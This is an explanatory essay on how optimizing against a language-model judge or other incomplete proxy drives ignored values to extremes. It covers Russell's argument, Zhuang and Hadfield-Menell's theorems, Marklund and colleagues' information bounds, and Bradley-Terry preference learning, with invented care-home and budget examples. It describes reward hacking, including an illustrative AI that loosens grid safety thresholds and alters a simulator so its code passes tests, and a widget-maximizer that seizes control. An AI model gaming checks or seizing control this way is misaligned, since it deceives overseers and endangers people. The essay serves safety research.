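# How optimizing against a language-model judge sacrifices the values the judge ignores

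## What a language-model judge is and how a variable can be ignored

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, that scores or compares texts such as answers to questions, summaries, computer code, and plans of action. Developers set the standard by describing it in a written prompt, training the judge on examples, or both. Judges are cheaper and faster than human raters, and on ordinary material their verdicts mostly match people's. Developers therefore use them not only for grading but also to guide searches that keep whatever the judge scores highest. If the score leaves out some feature of the outcome, even one that people value highly, the search tends to sacrifice that feature when doing so raises the score.

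### Judges, proxies and optimizers

The name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). The paper compared the verdicts of strong models with the preferences of 58 experts and of thousands of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The models agreed with the people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that later studies also found substantial agreement in summarization, reasoning and code generation. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that human preferences remain an important reference for checking any automatic judge.

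Most judges work in one of two ways. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads a single text and returns a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to write out its reasoning and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one. Pointwise scores can be converted into comparisons by picking the text with the higher score. A recorded choice between two texts, made by a person or a model, is called a preference comparison, and developers use these to train and test judges. Some developers also give the judge a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

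According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a language-model judge is meant to approximate human preferences. Its score is therefore a proxy, a quantity that someone optimizes in place of the value it stands for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective.

An optimizer is whatever searches for outputs with a high proxy score. The simplest one samples a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model over many rounds so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A planning system builds courses of action and compares them. Reward hacking occurs when any of these raises the proxy score while lowering the value the proxy stands for. The survey describes a common pattern in which a high proxy score goes together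 with real quality early in training, but later the optimizer reaches outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, and superficial features dominate the score.

### Asking what people would approve of on reflection

One response is to ask the judge a better question, such as how far people would approve of a plan if they were better informed and had thought about it longer, rather than how helpful or safe the plan is. This is called idealized approval. *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the wiki Arbital, develops a version of the idea. Its agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The essay also describes how one might build such an agent from a system that answers questions in ordinary language. A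 program queries the system for the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It does this for every available action and takes the one with the highest rating. The question-answering system is a judge, and the loop over actions is a very simple optimizer.

The approach is attractive because Hugh never has to do the rating, so one Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs. The imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, none of which anyone has to provide. Nobody has to list everything people value, either. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay on Arbital, defines the whole target in one line as the extent to which the operator would consider an action good "upon reflection".

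In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed a related but far more ambitious idea called coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that this requires solving the whole problem of extrapolating what people want. Extrapolating a few hours of Hugh's thought is a smaller leap, which is partly why Christiano chose a short period. Very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in ways nobody expects.

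Idealized approval, if anyone could measure it, would account for everything people care about on reflection. A language-model judge returns an estimate of it. In *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, Oleg Trott proposed that a language model could be given that instruction in plain words, because a more capable model would better understand the intended meaning. A commenter replied that a model trained only to predict text would produce the text most likely to follow such a prompt on the internet, rather than do what the person would have wanted. That objection applies less to a model further trained to follow instructions, but a judge's prompt can still cover every human value while its score depends on only some of them.

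Christiano expected mistakes in an approval-directed system to be fairly mild. He argued that if Hugh, the human overseer, were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, would act halfheartedly and someone would soon notice. This seems plausible when Arthur chooses among a handful of ordinary actions, but less so when he searches through millions. A superficial rating ignores a lot, and a wide search is likely to find actions that exploit what it ignores.

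### Russell's argument about unmentioned variables

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the general form of this worry in November 2014. His comment, *Of myths and moonshine*, was part of a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* on Edge.org, a website where scientists publish and discuss essays. Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for rather than what they want.

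Money, time and space used to maintain an unmentioned variable could usually go to a mentioned one instead. Each such transfer raises the objective, and the loss in the unmentioned variable doesn't lower it, so the optimizer continues until there is nothing left to transfer. Russell's "often" is needed because the argument depends on this trade-off. If lowering the unmentioned variable doesn't raise the objective, the optimizer has no reason to lower it, and the variable may end up anywhere. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved under what conditions the loss to people becomes arbitrarily large.

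A reply titled *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that the claim can hold even for modest goals. An AI that maximizes widget production gains from taking over the world's widget industry, and then the world. An AI that only has to produce 15 widgets can also gain from taking control, even though it could apparently just build them and leave everything else alone. Suppose its utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and random events disturb production. Its expected utility is then minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between the average of v and 15. Even if it produces 15 widgets on average, it can still raise its expected utility by reducing the variance, through spare capacity, control of suppliers and the removal of anyone who might interfere. The same applies to a judge whose scale stops at 10. An optimizer that maximizes the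 expected score still gains from making a 10 more certain, although it has less to gain than it would on an unlimited scale.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in 2007 in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building. The pump cannot process English, so he specifies the goal as increasing her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body far into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The original wish sounded safe to him because he never considered the plans he would have ranked lowest.

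Unlike the Outcome Pump, which has no information about mothers, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about them. But Yudkowsky's story is about how much a goal has to contain before it is safe to optimize, not about what an AI can predict or understand, as he clarified in a note added in May 2024. A language-model judge might correctly describe why people would hate a plan and still give it a high score.

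### An invented example: the care home

Suppose a company that runs care homes trains a judge on preference comparisons between existing plans for the homes, which differ in things like staffing, handrails and medication checks. The raters prefer the safer plan each time, and the judge learns to score plans on residents' safety. All the plans leave residents free to come and go, so the raters never have to consider that freedom. The company then runs an optimizer against the judge, and the optimizer finds a plan that locks the doors. The judge gives this plan a higher score because residents no longer wander into traffic or fall on icy pavements.

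To put a number on the loss, suppose people value a plan at its safety points, plus 40 points if residents can leave when they like. The judge counts only the safety points.

| Plan | Safety points | Free to leave? | Judge's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: present routine | 70 | yes | 70 | 110 |
| B: more night staff | 82 | yes | 82 | 122 |
| C: more night staff, locked doors | 95 | no | 95 | 95 |

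The judge and people both rank B above A. But the judge ranks C first, while people rank it last, below the routine the company set out to improve.

### Three faults that can produce the same bad choice

Freedom to leave is an ignored variable in this example because people value it but it has no effect on the score. Once somebody has thought of the variable, they can test it by changing only whether the doors are locked in a plan, with the safety points held fixed. If the score stays the same, the judge ignores the variable.

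A judge can also count freedom but give it too little weight. If freedom earns 5 points instead of 40, plan B scores 87 and the locked plan still wins with 95. If it earns 20, plan B scores 102 and the judge chooses correctly among these three plans, but a locked plan with 105 safety points would still beat plan B. With too small a weight, the optimizer still has to find enough extra safety to outweigh the points for freedom. If the judge ignores freedom, any extra safety is enough, so the judge would prefer a locked plan with 82.1 safety points to plan B, which has 82 and leaves the residents free.

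Wrong weights can still do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small model with a real goal and an intermediate state on the way to it. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the intermediate state, the policy that scores best on the proxy can be to stay there forever, because reaching the real goal commits the agent to a long time in a state that earns almost nothing.

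In the remaining case, the judge gets the facts wrong. Suppose it does give freedom the full 40 points, but the plan describes the locked doors as a "managed entrance" and the judge takes this to mean that residents can walk out. Plan C then scores 135. Christiano noticed the same danger with a human rater, Hugh, who might rate some actions highly only because he does not understand them. An agent that maximizes his rating might find and take those actions. Telling the judge that the doors are locked lowers plan C's score to 95, so plan B wins, but the same information would not change the score given by a judge that ignores freedom.

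*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classifies proxy errors differently. It separates misweighting, where the proxy contains the right concerns in the wrong proportions, from errors of scope, where the proxy measures a concern over too small a domain. Its example of a scope error is a city that monitors traffic speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The speed on local streets is an ignored variable in the same sense as in the care home example. One could also call an ignored variable an extreme case of misweighting, with a weight of exactly zero. But a zero weight is harder to notice than other wrong weights, because no plan's score changes with the variable and so nothing prompts anyone to ask about it.

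### Why an accurate judge can still ignore a variable

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy as agreement with reference verdicts on a fixed collection of cases. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for instance, the preference tests turn the judge's verdicts and the reference verdicts into pairwise preferences and measure how often the two agree. Applied to the care-home judge, this procedure would give a perfect result. Plans A and B both leave residents free, so the value to people contains the same 40 points on both sides of the comparison, and the points cancel:

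(82 + 40) − (70 + 40) = 82 − 70 = 12

The judge picks the right winner by the right margin, as it will for every pair of plans in which freedom is the same on both sides. No number of such pairs can distinguish a judge that gives freedom 0 points from one that gives it 40. More careful raters would not help, because they would give the same answers on these pairs. A nonzero but wrong weight can go undetected in the same way. If even a few of the ordinary plans had restricted residents' movements, the raters' choices could have revealed the error.

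High accuracy is therefore evidence about plans like those in the test. It is little evidence about plans that differ from all of them in some respect that people care about, and an optimizer has many chances to produce such plans. The economic analysis in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a related example, in which a reward model partly rewards a spurious feature instead of ignoring a valued one. The reward model appears predictive in training, yet reinforcement learning against it lowers the true rate at which people accept the outputs. In the care home, freedom first differs when the judge compares plan B with the plan with the locked doors, and by then the judge is choosing the plan that the company will carry out.

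## Why optimization pushes ignored variables to extremes

Locking the doors in the care home increased safety, which the judge counted, but reduced freedom, which it ignored. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of this kind of trade-off. We can use it to work out how far an optimizer will take the trade-off, when people end up worse off than they started, and when their loss has no limit.

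### A model of shared resources

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. Their utility U is a continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute, so they always prefer more of each. A robot can change the world on their behalf, but only within the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s lists the values of all the attributes. The constraint represents limited resources. C also strictly increases in every attribute, because more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute has a minimum value.

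The person cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot raises the proxy little by little and is assumed to eventually approach the highest value the constraint allows. The results don't depend on anything else about its method, so they apply equally to reinforcement learning and to a planning system, as long as the search succeeds. If the proxy is a judge's score, the counted attributes are the features of an outcome that affect the score, and the others are the ignored variables.

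Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state under this process, every ignored attribute is at its minimum. If some ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and free some resources, because every attribute uses some. The robot could then use those resources to increase a counted attribute, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy would not yet be at its highest value, and the world would not have settled.

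In this model, the "extreme values" in Russell's warning are the floors. But the theorem shows only where the ignored attributes end up, and people may not mind that very much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad.

### An example in which the loss is mild

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model requires the squares of the attributes to total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

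Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares already total 100, so no attribute can rise unless another falls. The table shows the system's values as the two counted attributes rise together and the two ignored ones fall together.

| State | Proxy | Sum of ignored attributes | True value |
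|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete proxy helps people for the first half of the process, raising true value from 16 to 20, the highest value the constraint permits. True value then falls and ends below where it started. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the proxy would not see the decline. The last step is especially wasteful, since it adds 0.1 to the proxy and takes 1.9 from true value.

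Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility people get when a little more of the shared resource goes to that attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In this example, each sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so people gain about seven times as much as they lose from a transfer from diversity to revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and no transfer can help. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the starting sensitivities are reversed, so people lose about seven times as much as they gain from a further transfer. The optimizer continues because the proxy does not include the losses.

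The designers would have done no better by counting a different pair of attributes, because by symmetry the system ends at a true value of 14.1 whichever two they count. Whether the optimization does harm depends on the starting point, though. From (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth only 10, the same optimization would raise true value to 14.1, because the ignored attributes are already at their floors and can't be driven any lower.

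### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization "u-costly" if driving the proxy to its highest possible value brings true utility down to u or below, whatever route the robot takes. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimization is certain to do this much harm for any choice of u, however low.

The guarantee requires that, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than u. The guarantee also requires at least one ignored attribute to have a low enough minimum value. How low depends on u, because a larger loss requires the attribute to fall further.

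Compactness fails if, for example, two attributes, a and b, have no floors and the only constraint is that a + b may not exceed 4. If utility is a + b, the state (1000, −996) is worth as much as (2, 2). An optimizer that counts only a can raise it forever while b falls forever, and people need not lose anything, because each extra unit of a makes up for a lost unit of b. Compactness rules out this unlimited trade-off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Whenever it fails, a robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

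The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the same transfer of resources as Theorem 1. The feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. If an ignored attribute is lowered slightly from that state and the freed resources are used to raise a counted one, the proxy becomes higher than in any state worth at least u. If the floor is low enough to permit this change, a robot that maximizes the proxy will eventually reach a proxy value at least this high, and every state with such a value is worth less than u.

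Suppose someone divides a budget of 4 among food, housing, medicine and companionship, and the value to them is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. An even split is best, with a total value of 4 ln 1 = 0. The proxy counts only food, housing and medicine, so the optimizer takes from companionship and divides what it takes equally among the other three.

| Company | Each counted need | Proxy | True value |
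|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.79 | −1.52 |
| 0.01 | 1.33 | 0.86 | −3.75 |
| 0.0001 | 1.33 | 0.86 | −8.35 |

The proxy can never exceed 3 × ln(4/3), or about 0.863, because there are only 4 units to spend, but true value has no lower limit. Each time the optimizer halves the amount of company, the person loses another 0.69, but the halving frees only half as much money as the one before. The damage therefore grows relative to the gain in the proxy. As company falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the proxy rises by 0.07 while true value falls by 2.23.

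The recommendation system could not do this much damage because its ignored attributes contributed 14 points at the start and could not contribute less than 0. People could lose at most those 14 points, and the rise in revenue and engagement made up for 12.1 of them. In the budget example, company's contribution to value is a logarithm, which falls without limit as company approaches zero. The example fits the theorem exactly if we treat the logarithms themselves as the attributes, which then have no lower bound.

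The harm from ignoring a variable therefore depends on how bad its worst attainable value is for people. Residents of the care home lose 40 points when the doors lock, and they can lose them only once. If the judge ignored whether residents could breathe, they could lose far more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a common situation in which compactness holds. Three conditions are sufficient: (1) each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero; (2) utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute; and (3) the cost of a little more of any attribute never becomes negligible. The important condition is falling sensitivity, which means that people get less and less from each additional unit of whatever the optimizer is increasing, or have to give up more and more to get it. This is true of most things people want. Separate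 terms are less realistic, since the value of freedom may well depend on how safe one is, but Proposition 1 gives these conditions as sufficient, not necessary.

### The same problem in employment contracts

Economists studied this problem well before AI researchers did. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If pay depends more strongly on the measured tasks, employees shift effort away from the unmeasured ones. For instance, a teacher whose salary depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend less time on discussion and more on test practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites this work when comparing how people choose an AI's reward with how they design incentives for other people.

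The teacher's hours are the shared resource, the test scores are the proxy, and discussion is the ignored attribute. But teachers usually care about more than their salary, and many would keep some discussion in their lessons out of habit or conscience, even if it lowered their pay. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model optimizes only the proxy, so it gives up the ignored attribute completely. An AI system trained on human text might have habits more like the teacher's, at least until the optimization is strong enough to remove them.

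### When an ignored variable survives

Russell claimed only that an optimizer will "often" push ignored variables to extremes. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, this always happens, because they exclude the cases in which it doesn't. Real judges and plans do not always satisfy those assumptions, so the excluded cases are worth examining.

An ignored variable might not compete for any resource, like the colour of the care home's front door when every colour of paint costs the same. This cannot happen in the model, because every attribute uses some of the shared resource. But some things people value use very little of any resource. For example, a polite letter to a resident's family takes about as long to write as a rude one.

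Some variables that the judge ignores rise together with one it counts. In a care home, for example, night staff who prevent falls also keep residents company. A judge that counts falls and ignores company will still favour plans with more company, as long as hiring staff is the best way to prevent falls. This stops being true if the optimizer finds a cheaper way, such as floor sensors that call a nurse from another building, and a wider search is more likely to find one. Past experience with the judge would not reveal this risk, because company and safety had always improved together.

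The lower limit might also be harmless. If the law requires bedrooms to be at least 18 degrees, an optimizer that ignores comfort will set the heating to 18 and spend the savings elsewhere. Residents may be uncomfortable, but they will not freeze. Here the law protects something the judge ignores, but such protection covers only variables that legislators have already thought of, and it works only if the optimizer cannot find a way around the rule.

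Finally, the search may be too weak to find the harmful plan. Suppose one in 10,000 plans that a language model proposes for the care home involves locking the doors. If the company samples 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that any of them involves locking the doors is about 1%. If it samples 100,000, the chance is more than 99.99%. This is one reason why the same judge might work well for picking the best of a few answers but fail when a developer uses it for much heavier optimization.

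A judge whose scale stops at 10 also falls outside Theorem 1, which assumes that more of a counted attribute always raises the proxy. But as with the 15 widgets, the optimizer can still gain by making success more certain. Suppose a plan scores 10 if all goes well and 0 if a resident has an accident. With a 2% chance of an accident, the expected score is 9.8. If locking the doors halves that chance, the expected score rises to 9.9. The gain is small, but the score includes no penalty for locking the doors.

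The remaining gain is at most 0.2, so even a light penalty for restricting residents would outweigh it, but no one included such a penalty. The cap works better if the judge reads a plan once and gives it a 10 without considering what might go wrong. The optimizer then has no reason to make success more certain, although people may well want it to.

### Whether every small error is disastrous

Yudkowsky has argued, under the name "fragility of value", for something close to the view that optimizing any imperfect proxy hard enough leads to disaster. He gives the example of a future that preserves everything people value except their dislike of boredom, so they spend eternity repeating one perfect experience.

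In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument for this idea. The closest he found is that a slightly wrong measure of value may match true value quite well within a limited set of options, but the two may be unrelated across the far larger set that a strong optimizer searches. If they are unrelated, you learn nothing about an option's true value from its having the highest possible score. You should then expect the option to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to anyone.

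Carlsmith does not consider this an airtight proof that a measure of value has to be exactly right, because such a proof would need to say much more about when and why the relation between the two measures breaks down. He also applies the argument to people, whose values differ at least slightly. If every small difference were enough to ruin the result, most people with the power to optimize the world would make one that was worthless by other people's values. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better than that.

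The budget example supports his caution. Suppose the proxy includes the logarithm of company but gives it a weight other than 1, the correct weight for all four needs. With these formulas, the optimizer divides the budget in proportion to the weights.

| Weight on company | Company after optimization | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | −0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.28 |
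| 0.01 | 0.013 | −3.47 |
| 0 | approaches 0 | falls without limit |

An error of 10% in the weight causes almost no loss, even though the optimizer maximizes the proxy completely. Half the right weight still causes only a tolerable loss. The loss becomes unlimited only when the weight is zero. With any positive weight, company's value under the proxy rises as it grows scarce, until the optimizer gains nothing by reducing it further. In a problem like this one, giving a variable some weight matters much more than getting the weight exactly right.

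In other problems, a small error in the proxy can lead to the worst possible result, as in the three-state model from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose the final goal is worth 100, the intermediate step −1 and the ordinary state 0. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state, which it has a 1% chance of leaving at each step. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states, which earns an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy's only error is to value the intermediate step at +1 instead of −1, a difference of 2 points on a scale that runs to 100. By the proxy, staying at the intermediate step earns 1 per step and cycling earns 0.99. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible.

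The error does so much harm in this environment because the agent cannot visit the highly rewarding state often, but can remain as long as it likes in a state that leads to the goal and is unpleasant in itself. The theorem about severe misalignment covers only the three-state model, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also cites a real case. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from people. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung because the learned reward function favoured states from which a person would expect success.

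So the size of an error is a poor predictor of the size of the harm. In the budget example, when the proxy gives company some weight, each further transfer raises the proxy score by less, and the optimizer stops early. In the three-state model, the agent can collect the same mistaken reward at every step without using anything up, so the incentive never shrinks, even when the error is small.

How an AI uses a measure matters as well as the measure's accuracy. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a nearly worthless world if an AI optimizes them extremely hard. But he expects errors in a value to matter much less when an AI uses it to reject unacceptable actions than when the AI maximizes it. He compares recognizing cats in unfamiliar pictures with creating the most cat-like picture possible.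 A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat may recognize cats well because nobody is searching for the pictures where its concept goes wrong, whereas maximizing the concept amounts to searching for them.

A care-home company might use the same judge to reject dangerous plans and let a manager choose among the rest, or it might adopt whichever plan scores highest. The first use exploits the judge's omissions much less, but it doesn't repair them, so a judge that ignores freedom will still approve a plan to lock the doors. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with strong goals of its own may search for a harmful action that its filter happens to permit, which would put the filter under optimization pressure too.

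### How much information a safe objective needs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy leaves out some attribute. Marklund and colleagues drop this assumption and conclude that any proxy may need to contain an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it.

One of their examples is an AI that writes and maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards it for reducing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages occur because sensors detect danger and shut down part of the grid, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but nobody can list all such tricks in advance.

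In the formal model, each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare its performance with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best that a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is what people can expect when a fully capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no information about their preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the whole world for an arbitrary purpose, so this value is normally much lower than the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between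 the two.

Their Theorem 1 states that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q)

Here V is the threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, and it grows as q approaches zero. Attainability, p, is calculated by taking the probability that a capable agent would bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and finding the highest value across all outcomes. We divide by p because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to tell the agent about roughly 1/p of them.

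With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference comparison conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but possible. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative. How alarming the theorem's result is depends on quantities in its formula that nobody has estimated for a real system.

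The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about any other's. This assumption fits a language-model judge poorly. A judge that has learned that people hate being locked in their bedrooms will probably not need to learn separately that they hate being locked in their bathrooms. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but one group's reward still reveals nothing about another's. The formula stays the same, except that p now refers to whole groups.

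They argue that this kind of generalization helps little, because a whole group is no easier to attain than a single member if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. That seems right for narrow groups, but people's values may also sort outcomes into broad ones, such as all the ways of running a care home that keep residents safe and free. Almost any environment permits some member of such a group. If p is close to 1, the requirement in the example above shrinks from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. So the strength of the result depends heavily on how well preferences generalize, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of that to later work.

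Both theorems concern a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. A designer who can watch the agent and correct the proxy can do better, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in their model.

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can convey, optimizing some proxy with some limited strength does better than the contemporary value. The optimizer maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the harmless policies chosen without any knowledge. The theorem requires only that some of those policies are sometimes better than others, so that even a little information can help to choose among them.

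Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable optimization strength exists, but not that the designers can find it. In the recommendation example, the best place to stop is at a proxy value of 10. The designers can't tell this from the proxy, which rises past 10 just as it did before. To know when to stop, they would have to measure diversity or well-being, which they left out of the proxy because both were hard to measure.

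## How ordinary examples leave a variable without a weight

In the budget example, the loss became unlimited only when the proxy gave companionship a weight of exactly zero. Developers rarely choose such weights by hand. They collect preference comparisons and train the judge until its scores reproduce the recorded choices. This process can leave a variable with no weight even if every rater values it.

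### Why a shared feature cancels

Most judges that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first option:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that these scores are never unique, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the differences between them.

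The simplest kind of score multiplies each feature of an option by a weight and adds up the results. Springall used such a score in 1973, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). If safety (s) and freedom to leave (f) describe a care-home plan, the difference between two plans' scores is

r(A) − r(B) = w_s × (s_A − s_B) + w_f × (f_A − f_B)

When residents are equally free under both plans, f_A − f_B is zero and the second term vanishes, whatever the weight w_f.

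Suppose safety and freedom are each scored from 0 to 1. The raters in the original example chose the safer plan every time, which would push the weight on safety up without limit, so suppose instead that they sometimes choose the less safe plan. Two plans have safety 0.8 and 0.6, both leave residents free (f = 1), and the weight on safety is 5. The safer plan scores 5 × 0.2 = 1 higher, so raters prefer it with probability 0.73. Later, an optimizer produces a plan for a locked home with safety 0.95 and freedom 0.

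| Weight on freedom | Probability of preferring the safer open plan to the other open plan | Score of the safer open plan | Score of the locked home | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 4.75 | locked |
| 0 | 0.73 | 4.0 | 4.75 | locked |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 4.5 | 4.75 | locked |
| 10 | 0.73 | 14.0 | 4.75 | open |

All four judges fit the raters' choices equally well, including the one that scores locking residents in above leaving the doors open. They differ only in how they score the open plans relative to the locked home. Locking the doors adds 0.15 to safety, which is worth 0.75 points, so a judge scores the locked home higher whenever its weight on freedom is below 0.75.

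More training on the same kind of comparison cannot correct this. After each comparison, training changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the two options differ in that feature. The options never differ in freedom, so its weight never changes, however many comparisons are used.

Even many locked homes in the data wouldn't help if they were never compared with open ones. Suppose half the comparisons are between two open homes and half between two locked ones. Freedom is then the same on both sides of every comparison, so it still cancels. Similarly, if two football leagues never play each other, the results rank the teams within each league but can't show which league is stronger. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) treats identifiability, whether the data can single out one set of values, as dependent on which options have been compared, and on their features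 if the model uses them. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about language models. If raters compare coding answers only with other coding answers, the data give no basis for comparing them with answers on another subject.

### The same rule in the study of consumer choice

Economists who study how people choose cars, jobs or ways of getting to work have known about this cancellation for decades. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* gives the basic rule that only differences in utility matter. A commuter's income, for example, is the same whether she drives or takes the bus. If it adds equally to the value of both trips, we can't tell from her choice how much it adds.

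Income can still affect which option she prefers. In the choice model developed by the economist Daniel McFadden, as described in the manual for the statistics program Stata, the program estimates a separate income coefficient for each alternative except a reference alternative. With the bus as the reference, the coefficient for driving measures how far a higher income shifts people from the bus to the car.

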